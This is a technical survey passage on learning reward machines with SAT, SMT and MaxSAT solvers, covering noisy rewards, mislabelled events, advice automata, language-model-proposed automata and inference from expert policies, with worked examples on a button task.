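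To see how much depends on the bound, we can change the rewards in the button sample to 0 for b, 0, 0.95, 0 for abb, and 0, 1.25, 0, 0 for abab:

| Bound ε | Smallest machine | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.15 | none | 0.95 and 1.25 follow the same prefix |
| from 0.15 to just under 0.625 | three states | b after a still differs from every other b |
| 0.625 or more | one state | a mean of 0.625 covers every reward for b |

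The true bound is 0.2. A guess up to three times too large gives the same answer, but no machine fits if the guess is half the true bound. The safe range shrinks when different outcomes have similar rewards. The bound also applies to transitions without noise, so with ε = 0.2 the solver can merge a step whose reward is exactly −0.1 with one whose reward is 0.

#### The same condition without real numbers

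A SAT encoding can handle bounded reward noise without an SMT solver. Rewards fit within an interval of length 2ε exactly when every two of them differ by at most 2ε, and clauses can express this pairwise condition. The program keeps the Boolean variables o(p, ℓ, r), lets several of them be true for one transition, and adds ¬o(p, ℓ, r) ∨ ¬o(p, ℓ, r′) only when r and r′ differ by more than 2ε. It then sets the transition's output to the midpoint between the smallest and largest rewards observed there in the traces.

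This works well for a few dozen reward values. But with continuous noise, nearly every recorded reward is distinct, so the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of recorded rewards. Using real-valued variables avoids this growth.

### Repairing outputs and estimating means

SRMI, the algorithm of Corazza and colleagues, runs the agent with a current hypothesis and stores all traces in A and the counterexamples in X. A trace is a counterexample if one of its rewards differs by more than ε from the mean that the hypothesis predicts.

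When SRMI gets a counterexample, it first tries to repair the hypothesis by shifting its outputs without changing any transitions. This needs no search, because the program can replay the traces in X, collect the rewards on each transition, and check that the rewards on any one transition differ by at most 2ε. The repaired machine is still minimal, because no smaller machine was consistent with the old counterexamples, so none can be consistent with the larger set.

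For example, suppose the hypothesis for the noisy button task predicts a mean reward of 1.0 for a transition, based on earlier rewards of 0.9 and 1.1, and the agent then earns 1.25. The three rewards span 0.35, so with ε = 0.2, a new mean between 1.05 and 1.1 is within ε of them all. If the agent earned 0 for the same transition instead, the rewards would span more than 2ε, and SRMI would call the solver to find a new structure, starting again from one state.

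The solver's means are not good estimates, because the solver can return any values that satisfy the inequalities. Corazza and colleagues give the example of a one-state machine that rewards one event with between 0 and 1 and another with between 10 and 100. The second event requires ε to be at least 45, and at ε = 45 the solver can set the mean for the first event anywhere from −44 to 45.

SRMI therefore re-estimates every mean after each repair or new inference. It replays the traces in A on the new machine, skips those inconsistent with it, and collects the rewards on each transition. The estimate for each transition is the midrange, halfway between its smallest and largest rewards. An ordinary average can break consistency. For example, rewards of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.3 average 1.0, which is 0.3 from the last reward, whereas the midrange of 1.1 is within 0.2 of all four. The midrange approaches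 the true mean only if the noise is symmetric, which the main version of the algorithm assumes. The pseudocode gives no rule for transitions that no trace uses, so an implementation needs a default for them.

#### When two distributions overlap

SRMI can converge to the right means only if noise never completely hides the difference between two rewards. Formally, it assumes that any two output distributions that fit inside the same interval of length 2ε have the same mean, where ε is half the width of the widest distribution.

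A uniform distribution from 0.1 to 0.2 and another from 0 to 1 violate the assumption. The second gives ε = 0.5, and both fit between 0 and 1 even though their means are 0.15 and 0.5, so no amount of data would force the solver to separate them. If the first ran from 0.1 to 0.9 instead, both means would be 0.5 and merging the two would be harmless.

Reward distributions may overlap and still satisfy the assumption, but the solver may then need many traces to tell them apart. In Corazza and colleagues' Mining task, the reward for selling gold is uniform between 0.8 and 1.2, and the reward for platinum is uniform between 0.9 and 1.3. Together they span 0.5, which is more than 2ε = 0.4, so the assumption holds. However, a machine that treats the two ores alike remains consistent until the traces contain a gold reward and a platinum reward that differ by more than 0.4. The chance of this is 1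 in 32 with one random sale of each ore, and about three in four with ten sales of each. The consistency condition uses only the most extreme rewards, whereas a statistical test on the averages would use all of them.

### The Mining and Harvest experiments

Corazza and colleagues compared SRMI with two other methods. The first, JIRP by Xu and colleagues, searches for a machine that matches every reward exactly. The second is a baseline meant to average out the noise. When it encounters a counterexample, it replays the same trajectory several times, estimates the mean rewards, and passes these estimates to the exact inference method. It also requires the smallest distance between two different means as a parameter. They ran each method ten times on each task, with Z3 as the solver.

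Mining is the platinum task described earlier, with gold as a second ore and traps to avoid. The agent sometimes slips when it moves. SRMI reached the optimal policy faster than the baseline, which replayed 20 traces per counterexample. JIRP timed out while inferring larger and larger reward machines.

Harvest is a farming cycle in which the agent should plant, water, harvest and sell in that order. The field is in good, medium or bad condition, and its condition at harvest time determines the average price. The designers supplied no special events, so each event label is the whole transition (the old condition, the action and the new condition). SRMI learned the optimal policy and JIRP timed out again. The baseline got stuck trying to collect five samples of the same trajectory. The field's condition changes at random, and the most likely change at each step has a probability of 0.8, so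 even if the agent repeats its actions exactly, the most likely sequence of 20 changes occurs only about 1% of the time.

Without noise, all three methods did equally well on both tasks. Corazza and colleagues conclude that SRMI has no runtime penalty in that case, but their graphs plot reward against the number of environment steps, so they provide little evidence about solving time. SRMI also had the correct bound in these experiments, so they don't test what happens when a designer guesses ε badly.

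### A budget for wrong outputs

A bound ε on the noise cannot handle an occasional reward that is completely wrong, such as a 0 that a faulty logger records instead of a 1. Any ε large enough to cover that error would also make correct rewards of 0 and 1 indistinguishable. The alternative is to require exact agreement but allow a limited number of exceptions.

Ulyantsev and colleagues handle wrong labels in DFA learning by assuming that at most K of the accept/reject marks are wrong. Each marked node λ of the prefix tree gets a variable f(λ), which is true if its mark may be wrong. The clause for an accepted string becomes ¬x(λ, q) ∨ z(q) ∨ f(λ), and the clause for a rejected string also gains f(λ).

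The formula must also limit the number of true f variables to K. It does this with a list of K nodes, where f(λ) is true exactly when λ is on the list. The nodes must appear in increasing order, because otherwise the solver could list the same K nodes in K! different orders. For n states and W marked nodes, the changes require on the order of nW + KW clauses.

The formula stays small, but the search becomes much harder. With 250 strings, there are 31,125 ways to choose two wrong marks and 7.8 billion ways to choose five. Ulyantsev and colleagues timed refutations of sizes one state too small, with 50 strings per state, 100 problems for each row and a limit of 1,800 seconds:

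| States in the formula | Flipped marks | With breadth-first numbering (s) | Without (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 11.6 | 257.1 |
| 5 | 2% | 46.4 | 1,296.7 |
| 6 | 1% | 110.1 | – |
| 6 | 2% | 581.7 | – |
| 7 | 1% | 995.3 | – |
| 7 | 2% | – | – |

A dash means that fewer than half of the problems finished. Doubling the noise multiplied the time by four or five. The clique method would not work here, because it relies on correct marks.

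When a DFA of the given size existed, the stronger competitor was an evolutionary algorithm by Lucas and Reynolds. The SAT method was slightly faster than it only with fewer than seven states, at most 4% noise and fewer than 50 strings per state. However, an evolutionary algorithm can't prove that its result is minimal, because it can't rule out smaller sizes.

#### What a budget does to the button task

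For reward machines, we can give each recorded reward its own error variable f and add it to the reward agreement clause. The original button sample then has a different minimum for each budget:

| Errors allowed | Smallest machine | Rewards it treats as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | three states | none |
| 1 | two states | the last 0 of abab |
| 2 | one state | both 1s |

If rewards are rare, even a small budget lets the solver treat all of them as errors. The same table shows why each recorded reward, rather than each edge of the prefix tree, should have its own error variable. The two 1s lie on the same edge, so a single error variable for that edge would remove both, and one state would be enough with K = 1.

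#### Letting the solver choose the number of errors

K is often hard to know in advance. A MaxSAT solver satisfies every hard clause while minimizing the total weight of the violated soft clauses. If the soft clauses are ¬f for every recorded reward, the solver finds the machine with n states that leaves the fewest rewards unexplained. Ulyantsev and colleagues proposed MaxSAT as future work because it would remove the need for the list of K places.

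MaxSAT minimises the errors for a given n, so the program still needs a way to weigh errors against extra states. Suppose each state adds a penalty of c and each error adds 1. For the button sample, the three machines in the table have total penalties of 3c, 2c + 1 and c + 2. Three states are best if c is below 1 and one state if c is above 1, so which machine is "minimal" depends on the chosen c. If the agent records every trace ten times, the errors count ten times as much, and three states remain best until c reaches 10. A rule that appears repeatedly in the data can therefore justify its extra states, while a single odd reward usually can't.

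### When the event labels are wrong

Wrong event labels are harder to handle, because they send the machine to the wrong state. Suppose the agent presses abab in the button task and earns 0, 1, 0, 0, but the log records bbab. The true machine outputs 0, 0, 0, 1 on bbab, so one wrong label makes two rewards look wrong. If the log also contains a correctly labelled trace bb with rewards 0, 0, no machine fits both traces, because they give different rewards for bb.

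Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, study this problem in a small office grid:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | start | coffee | | | |
| Bottom row | | obstacle | obstacle | office | |

The agent earns 1 if it brings coffee to the office without crossing an obstacle. Now suppose its sensor wrongly reports an obstacle in column 4 of the top row. From column 3 of the top row, the agent can go right and then down, which is a clear path and earns 1. It can also go down and then right, through a real obstacle, and earn 0. The log shows the same events for both routes: coffee, nothing, obstacle, office. One wrong cell is enough to rule out every reward machine. (Verginis and colleagues compare a slightly different pair of routes, whose sequences match only after one removes empty and repeated labels.)

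Some errors are harmless. If the task accepts either coffee or water and the sensor confuses the two, a consistent machine still exists. Other errors don't make the traces contradict each other, but the machine needs extra states to reproduce them. A search that raises the number of states n until it finds a consistent machine will then return a larger one. If the traces are contradictory, no consistent machine exists and the search never ends.

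Verginis and colleagues limit the search to four states and the sample to 20 traces, and use the last valid machine when inference fails. Checking for contradictory prefixes while building the tree would detect, without calling the solver, the cases where no consistent machine exists. It would not shorten the search when a machine exists but needs more than four states.

#### Correcting the labels first

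Their algorithm tries to correct the labels before relying on the reward machine. For every cell and event, it stores the probability that the event is there, and it labels the cell with all events whose probability is at least 0.5. It updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule after each sensor reading. If the sensor reports an obstacle 80% of the time when there is one and 20% of the time when there isn't, each report of an obstacle multiplies the odds by four. Starting from 0.5, the probability rises to 0.8 after one such report, 0.94 after two and 0.98 after three.

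The solver works with a fixed version of the labels. When the probabilities have moved far enough from that version, the algorithm adopts the new labels and restarts, discarding the hypothesis, the learned action values and all the counterexamples. It has to discard the counterexamples because they contain the old labels. A program that also stored which cells the agent visited could relabel the old traces and keep them.

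If the labels become correct after a finite number of episodes, and the episodes are long enough, the algorithm converges to an optimal policy. For the labels to become correct, the sensor must respond differently depending on whether an event is present, and repeated readings must supply new information. If a camera always mistook the same chair for an obstacle, the algorithm's confidence in the wrong label would grow with every visit.

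Verginis and colleagues tested the method on 75 floor plans of real houses, where the agent had to visit a bedroom or office and then the kitchen. They did five runs on each plan, for several sensor models. They report that the method converged better than ordinary Q-learning and better than a version with random labels that were never updated. For the version without updates, they removed 12 plans because inference took unreasonably long. Removing them favors that version in the comparison, and the long inference times show that a limit of four states does not guarantee short solving times when the labels are bad.

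The program solves its formulas with RC2, a MaxSAT solver, but the inference as described requires exact consistency. Soft clauses would be a natural extension for a sample with a few bad labels.

#### Weighting the possible traces

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) keeps the uncertainty in the sample instead of choosing one set of labels. Its method, Prob-IRM, builds on ISA and uses the same kind of logic-based learner, ILASP, instead of a SAT or SMT solver. Prob-IRM assumes that the agent always knows whether an episode ended in success, failure or neither, so only the events are uncertain.

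The method first converts each sensor reading into a probability that the event occurred, because many reports of a rare event are false alarms. In one of the paper's examples, coffee is available in 2 of 108 cells and the sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. When the sensor reports coffee, the probability that coffee is there is only 65%.

An episode then becomes a sequence of probabilities. Prob-IRM draws ten ordinary traces from it by deciding at random, for each step and event, whether the event happened. It removes empty labels and immediate repetitions, and gives each distinct trace a penalty that grows with the number of times it was drawn. It also adjusts the penalties for how often each outcome occurs, so that early failures don't outweigh the few successes. ILASP looks for the machine with the lowest sum of its length and the penalties of the traces it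 fails to explain.

This is the same trade-off as in the MaxSAT version of the button task, and it affects the search for the smallest machine in the same way. Raising n until every example fits no longer works, because a learner with too few states can accept the penalties for the examples it doesn't fit and stop. Prob-IRM therefore gives ILASP up to ten states from the start and uses a penalty on each rule to keep the machine small. The resulting machine minimizes the total penalty but may not have the fewest states.

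A single trace can't prove a learned reward machine wrong, so Prob-IRM relearns only when the machine's predictions of outcomes have been poor on average over many episodes. It accepts a new machine only if that machine scores better than the current one.

Parac and colleagues tested three tasks in a grid-world office and three in WaterWorld, where the agent must touch moving coloured balls in the right order. In the main experiments, only the sensor for the first required event was noisy (two sensors in the coffee-and-mail task). Prob-IRM performed nearly as well as an agent with a correct hand-written machine on most tasks. ISA, which treats every label as correct, did well on most tasks without noise but much worse with it. A recurrent neural network without a reward machine failed on all the office tasks.

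The weakest results were on longer tasks. When the agent had to visit a sequence of places with 80% reliable sensors, Prob-IRM did well for up to three places, began to struggle at four and dropped sharply at five. Parac and colleagues explain this by the falling chance of recording a successful episode without any errors. Noise also made learning the machine more expensive. The table gives the share of total running time that went to ILASP:

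| Task | Average, perfect sensors | Average, 90% reliable | Average, 80% reliable | Maximum, 80% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee to the office | <0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| Coffee and mail | 0.02% | 0.21% | 0.31% | 0.96% |
| Four places in order | 0.18% | 1.75% | 27.14% | 75.42% |
| Four colours in order | 3.90% | 2.99% | 5.83% | 30.66% |

The agent also has to keep a probability for each state of the machine while it acts, because it can't be sure which events have happened. The update treats every reading as new evidence, even when the agent hasn't moved. In the coffee example, three positive readings in the same cell raise the probability of having coffee from 65% to 96%, although they may all reflect the same sensor error. Parac and colleagues saw little practical effect from this in their experiments.

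Finite penalties also remove the guarantee that learning converges. In a constructed example, the agent succeeds by reaching either A or B, each edge of the machine adds 6 to the total being minimized, and the penalties for all traces sum to 10. Once the machine has an edge for A, adding one for B increases the total by 6, but ignoring the traces that reach B increases it by only 5 if both outcomes are equally common. As the proportion of A and B traces shifts, the learner switches back and forth between a machine that accepts only A and one that accepts only B, and never finds the one that accepts both. In the long run, the switches need more and more traces, with more than a billion of each kind by the hundredth machine, so endless switching is unlikely in practice. Infinite penalties would restore ISA's guarantee of convergence, but the machine would then have to fit every sensor error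 as well.

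## Adding prior knowledge as constraints

The button sample X is consistent with 108 three-state machines, and a designer who knows the task could rule out most of them without collecting another trace. Adding this knowledge to the formula as extra clauses only removes machines, so it can raise the smallest n but can't lower it.

### Facts about transitions and rewards

Many facts can be written directly with the d and o variables. For X and n = 3:

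| Fact | Clauses | Machines left | Can this kind of fact raise the smallest n? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing b at the start changes nothing | d(v0, b, v0) | 36 | yes |
| Pressing a never earns 1 | ¬o(p, a, 1) for every state p | 54 | no |
| A reward of 1 ends the task | the end(q) clauses below | 12 | by at most one state |
| All three | all of these | 3 | yes |

The third fact makes the state after the reward absorbing. It needs a new variable end(q) for each state and three groups of clauses:

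- o(p, ℓ, 1) ∧ d(p, ℓ, q) → end(q)
- end(q) → d(q, ℓ, q)
- end(q) → o(q, ℓ, 0)

Without the trace abab, two states were enough for the button task, because the machine could return to v0 after the reward. Requiring an absorbing state after the reward rules this out and brings the minimum back to three, as it was with the trace. This constraint adds at most one state if the sample is consistent with it, because we can take any consistent machine and redirect every transition that outputs 1 to a single new state that outputs 0 forever.

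Some definitions of a reward machine include states that end the episode. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026), for example, allows optional accepting and rejecting states. Two programs can therefore report different minimum sizes for the same traces if only one counts a final state toward the total.

Forbidding a reward for an event in every state does not increase the minimum number of states, provided that the sample obeys the rule and another reward is available. The traces fix the rewards on the transitions they use, and the solver can change the others without adding states. Adding a known transition as a constraint can increase the minimum. For example, if the sample contains only the trace b with reward 0, one state is enough, but the machine needs two if a must take it out of its starting state.

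If an event never matters, the program can delete it from every event label before it builds the prefix tree. This makes the formula smaller, but it can also raise the minimum. Suppose a light happened to flash during the only rewarded press of b. A one-state machine can then reward "b with light" and nothing else. Once the program deletes the light, the machine has to remember a, which takes two states. If the light did matter, the deletion may produce two identical event sequences with different rewards, which the tree builder detects. (A related rule, under which repeated labels leave the state unchanged, is mainly useful when the agent doesn't observe rewards.)

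All these facts should refer to v0, to every state, or to a property such as end(q), because a clause that mentions v1 or v2 by number can conflict with breadth-first numbering. If a fact contradicts the traces, the formula is unsatisfiable for every n, as with the wrong event labels studied by Verginis and colleagues. Giving each fact its own activation literal lets the solver report which facts it used in a refutation. With these facts added, the search can no longer safely stop when n reaches the number of prefixes with continuations, because a fact can require more states.

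### Advice about where rewards can occur

People often know something about when a task can give rewards, for example that none comes before event a, without knowing the machine's states. AdvisoRL, the algorithm of Neider and colleagues, takes such knowledge as one or more DFAs. Each advice DFA reads event labels and accepts the sequences that may earn a positive reward.

An advice DFA D is compatible with a reward machine if D accepts every nonempty event-label sequence for which the machine's last reward is positive. Advice can therefore forbid a positive reward at the end of a sequence that D rejects, but it can't require a reward for one that D accepts. For example, a machine that always outputs 0 is compatible with every D. Neider and colleagues leave advice that requires rewards for future work. They note that a second kind of DFA could restrict negative rewards in the same way.

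The formula must enforce compatibility on all sequences, including those in no trace. It does this by following the reward machine and D at the same time. For each machine state p and advice state h, a variable y(p, h) must be true if some sequence takes the machine to p and D to h. If h0 is the initial state of D, and D moves from h to h′ on ℓ, the constraints are:

| Constraint | Formula |
|---|---|
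| Both automata start in their initial states | y(v0, h0) |
| Both automata read the same label | y(p, h) ∧ d(p, ℓ, q) → y(q, h′) |
| No positive reward outside the accepted language | y(p, h) → ¬o(p, ℓ, r), whenever h′ is not accepting and r > 0 |

With m event labels and |D| advice states, the second constraint needs mn²|D| clauses, regardless of the traces. Five machine states, 128 labels and a five-state DFA give 16,000 clauses, far fewer than the millions that long episodes can produce.

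Two shortcuts that were safe for traces alone can now give wrong answers. The first is to take the possible rewards only from the sample. If the only recorded reward is 1, the machine has no valid output wherever the advice forbids a positive reward, so the program should always include 0 as a possible reward. The second is to leave out labels that don't appear in the sample. Suppose the advice says that an event c breaks the buttons for good. The trace b with reward 0 and the trace ab with rewards 0, 1 need only two states, but the machine needs a third state to enter after c, even if c never occurs in the sample. Unseen labels that every advice DFA treats alike can share one set of variables.

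### "No reward before a"

For the button task, this advice is a DFA with two states. It starts in h0, moves to h1 when it reads a, and stays there. Only h1 is accepting.

For n = 3, the advice adds 6 variables and 40 clauses: one for the start, 36 for reading labels together and three that forbid rewards. Only b read in h0 leads to a non-accepting state, so the last three clauses are y(p, h0) → ¬o(p, b, 1) for each state p.

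These clauses remove 48 of the 108 machines. In 36 of those 48, b leads from v0 to v1, so bb would earn 1 without any a. In the other 12, b leads from v0 to v2 and then from v2 to v1, so bbb would earn 1. The remaining 60 machines include the true one. The advice doesn't help determine the free transitions that matter only after the first a, such as a in v2.

The minimum for X stays at three. But if the agent's only trace so far is ab with rewards 0, 1, the advice raises the minimum from one to two, since without it a single state that always rewards b would be enough. In general, advice multiplies the minimum by at most |D| if the sample agrees with D. This is because we can combine a consistent machine with D into one automaton whose states are pairs (p, h), and replace every positive reward that D forbids with 0. With several advice DFAs, the factor is at most the product of their sizes.

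### Wrong advice

After each episode, AdvisoRL checks the new trace against every advice DFA and discards any DFA that the trace contradicts. This check can remove only advice that is too strict, because advice that is too permissive rejects no trace that occurs.

The check must cover every prefix of the trace. Neider and colleagues describe it using only the trace's last reward, which is not enough if episodes continue after a reward. Suppose the advice for the button task is wrongly "no reward before the second a", and the agent records abb with rewards 0, 1, 0. The last reward is 0, so a check of only the final step passes. But the reward of 1 after ab contradicts the advice, so the formula has no solution for any n.

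*Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues, 2024) proves that if advice is wrong, some sequence of at most 2(|A| + 1)|D| events refutes it, where |A| is the number of states in the true machine. The proof builds a DFA that tracks the true machine, the advice and whether the latest reward was positive, and that accepts exactly the sequences that refute the advice. A shortest accepted sequence never visits the same state twice, so the number of states limits its length. For the wrong button advice, which has three states, the bound is 24, though the sequence ab is enough to refute it. The bound assumes that every sequence is attainable.

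#### Restarting the search

Dropping advice removes clauses, so a smaller machine may become possible. Suppose the agent's first trace is aab with rewards 0, 0, 1. Under the wrong advice above, b must earn 0 after ε and after a, but 1 after aa, so the machine needs three states. The agent then records ab with rewards 0, 1, and AdvisoRL drops the advice. A one-state machine that always rewards b now fits both traces. A program that only increased n would continue from n = 3 and return a machine that isn't minimal.

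AdvisoRL avoids this by starting every search at n = 1. A faster program can start from any lower bound that doesn't depend on the discarded advice, such as the size of a clique in the incompatibility graph. With an activation literal for each advice DFA, the solver can also report which advice it used to refute a given n. If the refutation didn't use the discarded DFA, it remains valid, since the sample only grows.

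### How much advice helped

Neider and colleagues tested AdvisoRL in an office grid where the agent had to visit b, d, b again and then g. They write {bd} for the advice "eventually b, then eventually d". The figures come from 30 runs on a laptop. The steps and solving times are medians, and the number of inferences is a mean:

| Advice | Training steps (thousands) | Total inference time (s) | Number of inferences |
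|---|---|---|---|
| none | 454.5 | 149.0 | 6.1 |
| {b} | 307.5 | 13.9 | 5.0 |
| {bd} | 189.0 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| {bdb} | 144.0 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| {bdbg} | 142.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The paper claims that advice reduces inference time by up to two orders of magnitude, and the table supports this, with {bdbg} cutting the time by a factor of almost 300. However, {bdbg} describes the whole task except the size of the reward. The most modest advice, {b}, cut inference time by a factor of 11 and training steps by about a third.

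Most of the time saved came from faster individual inferences. Dividing the total time by the number of inferences gives roughly 24 seconds each without advice and a quarter of a second with {bdbg}.

Correct advice can also slow inference. With {g}, which names only the final goal, the agent needed fewer training steps than without advice, but inference took longer. Neider and colleagues saw many traces enter the sample in this case and suggest that naming the goal without the intermediate steps may be counterproductive. They also tested incorrect advice and report that the algorithm quickly eliminated it, but give no figures.

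In the second task, a taxi had to carry a passenger from A to B. The event f meant that the taxi and the passenger were both at B, which happened exactly when the task succeeded. Without advice, the solver therefore found a machine that rewarded f and stored no other information. This machine predicted every reward correctly, so no counterexample appeared, but it didn't help the agent keep track of the passenger. The cookie task had the same problem.

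The event a meant that the taxi was at A and the passenger was no longer there. The advice {a} forced the machine to record this event, which added a state, and the agent reached the optimal reward. The agent also reached it with {eabf}, which describes the full sequence, but not with {e}, {b} or {f}. Here the advice helped because it raised the minimum number of states, and only when it made the machine record the right event.

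### Automata proposed by language models

Writing an advice DFA still requires someone who knows the task and can construct automata. LARL-RM, an algorithm by Alsadat and colleagues, uses a language model instead (GPT-3.5-Turbo in the experiments). In one version of the prompt, they ask the model to act as an expert on traffic rules, explain the task step by step, map the steps to the available events and actions, and then list states and transitions. LARL-RM adds the resulting DFA to the same kind of SAT formula that AdvisoRL uses.

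When a trace contradicts the DFA, LARL-RM adds the trace to the prompt and has the language model generate another DFA. In one driving task, the first DFA required the car to pass a particular intersection, although any route to the destination earned the reward. The DFA generated after a counterexample did not have that requirement. A fixed query budget limits these attempts, and once it runs out, learning continues without advice. Because bad advice can interfere only a limited number of times, the convergence proof can treat the model as an adversary.

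Alsadat and colleagues report 30% faster convergence across two driving tasks, with each curve averaged over five runs. Incompatible advice could make learning slower than no advice would if LARL-RM kept the original DFA instead of asking again.

#### Asking smaller questions

*L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi et al., 2024) reports that in exploratory tests, a language model asked for a complete DFA returned "seemingly random structure". Its method instead asks the model only whether particular strings are acceptable. A SAT-based learner finds two minimal DFAs that fit the examples so far, picks a string that one accepts and the other rejects, asks the model about it, and adds the answer to the examples.

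The model, Mixtral-8x7B, often produced reasoning that expressed uncertainty and then gave an invented answer. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore allowed "unsure" as a third answer, which the SAT-based learner ignores, and this improved the results. Confident wrong answers are harder to handle because the exact learner must fit them like any other example, which may require extra states. The method also needed examples from expert demonstrations, even when the prompt contained all the rules of the task.

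*CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026) also uses a language model to answer questions about strings, but its DFA learner is designed to handle some wrong answers. The agent tries each learned skill in the environment, and a failed attempt becomes a counterexample. In Minecraft, the agent found a diamond while obeying "sleep at night" in all five trials, while none of the four code-writing baselines did both in any of their five trials. Execution can miss an error if the learned automaton lacks an event that the instruction depends on and the available success check also ignores that event. The agent can then appear to succeed while violating the instruction.

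#### Complete reward machines

Other methods let a language model write the whole reward machine. In Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues' *ARM-FM* (2025), one model proposes a machine and code for detecting its events, a second model criticises them over several rounds, and a person can approve or correct the result. Castanyer and colleagues compared models on 1,000 tasks, using another language model as the judge. Larger models did better, but the judge could make mistakes.

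Because the traces record rewards, a program can test the proposed machine more strictly by replaying the traces on it. If every reward matches, the machine's size is an upper bound on n, and the solver can then check whether fewer states are enough.

Parac, Ardon and colleagues compared generated machines with reference machines written by experts. Over 12 tasks with ten runs each, the generated machine was equivalent to the reference in 114 of 120 runs and malformed in the other six. When the model received the reference events instead of choosing its own, all 120 matched. The task descriptions stated the rules almost completely, for example "Go to a red triangle, then a green triangle, then a blue triangle", so the model had to translate a rule rather than infer it. The agents then trained with the expert-written machines, so the policy results don't show how an error in a generated machine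 would affect learning.

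## Inferring the machine when rewards are not observed

A recording of an expert, such as a robot stacking blocks, shows what the expert did but usually not what reward it received. Without the rewards, the reward agreement clauses of the trace encoding cannot be written. The other clauses only ensure that the machine is deterministic and that every prefix leads to some state, so a one-state machine satisfies them whatever the expert did.

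When rewards are not observed, the evidence for the reward machine has to come from an expert's behaviour. Suppose the expert chooses actions based only on the environment's state and the reward machine's state. If the expert acts differently in the same environment state after two event histories, the machine must be in different states after those histories. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) uses such pairs of histories to infer the machine with a SAT solver. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for rewards that explain an agent's behaviour.

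### The prefix tree policy

The input is a prefix tree policy, which gives the probability of each action for each attainable sequence of event labels and each environment state in which that sequence can end. Its depth-l restriction covers only sequences of up to l labels. Shehab and colleagues label states rather than transitions, but the argument is the same.

They assume that the agent maximises its discounted reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. The bonus is λ times the entropy of the action probabilities, and with λ > 0 there is exactly one optimal policy. Such an agent takes better actions more often but still takes the others. For the button task, with λ = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9 as in their experiments, the optimal probabilities work out as follows:

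| Machine state | Prefixes of up to two events that lead there | Press a | Press b |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | ε, b, bb | 54% | 46% |
| v1 | a, aa, ba | 46% | 54% |
| v2 | ab | 50% | 50% |

An observer sees only the probabilities after each prefix, not the first column. These include three different distributions in a single environment state, so the machine needs at least three states. The search can therefore start at n = 3, just as a clique in the incompatibility graph can set the starting size.

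### The clauses

Shehab and colleagues use one Boolean variable for each possible edge of the machine, like d(p, ℓ, q) in the trace encoding, and no variables for rewards. The determinism constraint corresponds to the "at most one target" clauses, and the full specification constraint to the "at least one target" clauses. The formula adds negative examples and an optional non-stuttering constraint.

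A negative example is a pair of prefixes after which the agent's action probabilities differ in some environment state. Shehab and colleagues write the edges for each event label as an n × n matrix of Boolean variables. Multiplying the matrices along a prefix gives a vector that marks the state the machine ends in. The vectors for the two prefixes in a negative example must mark different states.

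Written out in full, this product is an "or" over all paths through the machine, which grow exponentially in number with prefix length. The x variables and run propagation clauses of the trace encoding avoid this growth. A negative example for prefixes λ and μ then becomes the clause ¬x(λ, q) ∨ ¬x(μ, q) for every state q. Heule and Verwer's encoding has the same clauses for conflicting nodes (type 9). They are redundant there, but here they encode all the evidence.

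Identical behaviour also doesn't prove that two prefixes lead to the same state, although different behaviour does prove that they lead to different ones. The search assigns prefixes to the same state only to keep the machine small.

#### Non-stuttering

The non-stuttering constraint, d(p, ℓ, q) → d(q, ℓ, q), means that if an event takes the machine into a state, the same event keeps it there. This suits tasks where the duration of an event doesn't matter, such as visiting a room, but it would be wrong for a task that requires pressing the same button twice in a row.

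If the constraint holds, the program can shorten every run of identical labels to a single label, so aab becomes ab. The button machine satisfies the constraint. The button task has 74 negative examples among prefixes of up to three events, but only 16 after this shortening.

### A negative example in the button task

The agent presses a 54% of the time at the start and 46% of the time after a, so the prefixes ε and a form a negative example. The machine starts in v0, so it must be in a different state after a, which gives the clause ¬d(v0, a, v0). For n = 1, v0 is the only possible target, so full specification requires d(v0, a, v0). This contradicts the first clause, so one state is not enough.

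Any other negative example would also rule out the one-state machine, because that machine is in v0 after every prefix.

All prefixes of up to two events together give 15 negative examples. These require different states after ε, a and ab, which we call v0, v1 and v2. Since the behaviour after b differs from that after a and after ab, b must lead from v0 back to v0. Similarly, a must lead from v1 back to v1. Only the two transitions out of v2 are still free, which allows nine transition functions. Non-stuttering reduces these to two, because b must then stay in v2 and a can no longer lead to v0. Prefixes of three events determine which of the two is correct, since the agent still presses both buttons equally often after aba and abb.

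### What behaviour cannot reveal

The solver finds only the machine's transitions. To find the rewards, Shehab and colleagues run an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning method on the combined states of the environment and the machine. They constrain the reward to depend only on the machine's state and the event label.

Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. In the button task, suppose the agent gets a reward of 0.9 for the first a, −0.1 for each further a before the next b, and 0 for b. The reward now comes one step earlier, and the small penalty for each extra a makes up for the discounting. The agent therefore presses the buttons with exactly the same probabilities as before, so no amount of data from this agent could show which reward function is the real one.

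Shehab and colleagues therefore aim for a weaker match. Two reward machines are policy-equivalent in an environment if their optimal policies give the same prefix tree policy. Machines that output the same rewards on every sequence are always policy-equivalent, but the button example shows that policy-equivalent machines can output different rewards. Policy equivalence also depends on the environment, because parts of the machine that no attainable sequence reaches can't affect behaviour there. A recovered machine may predict the agent's behaviour perfectly in one building and fail in another with a different layout.

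### How much of the policy is enough

Shehab and colleagues prove that the algorithm returns a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one if it is given the prefix tree policy to depth |S|·u_max². Here |S| is the number of environment states, and u_max is an upper bound on the number of states in the true machine.

In the proof, the true machine and a candidate run side by side in the environment. Each step combines an environment state, a state of the true machine and a state of the candidate, so there are at most |S|·u_max² combinations. Suppose two long histories show that the candidate is wrong because they leave it in the same state but the agent behaves differently after them. If a history visits the same combination twice, we can cut out everything in between without changing where it ends. After all such cuts, the two histories still expose the error, and neither is longer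 than the number of combinations. A candidate that passes every test up to this depth therefore passes all longer ones too.

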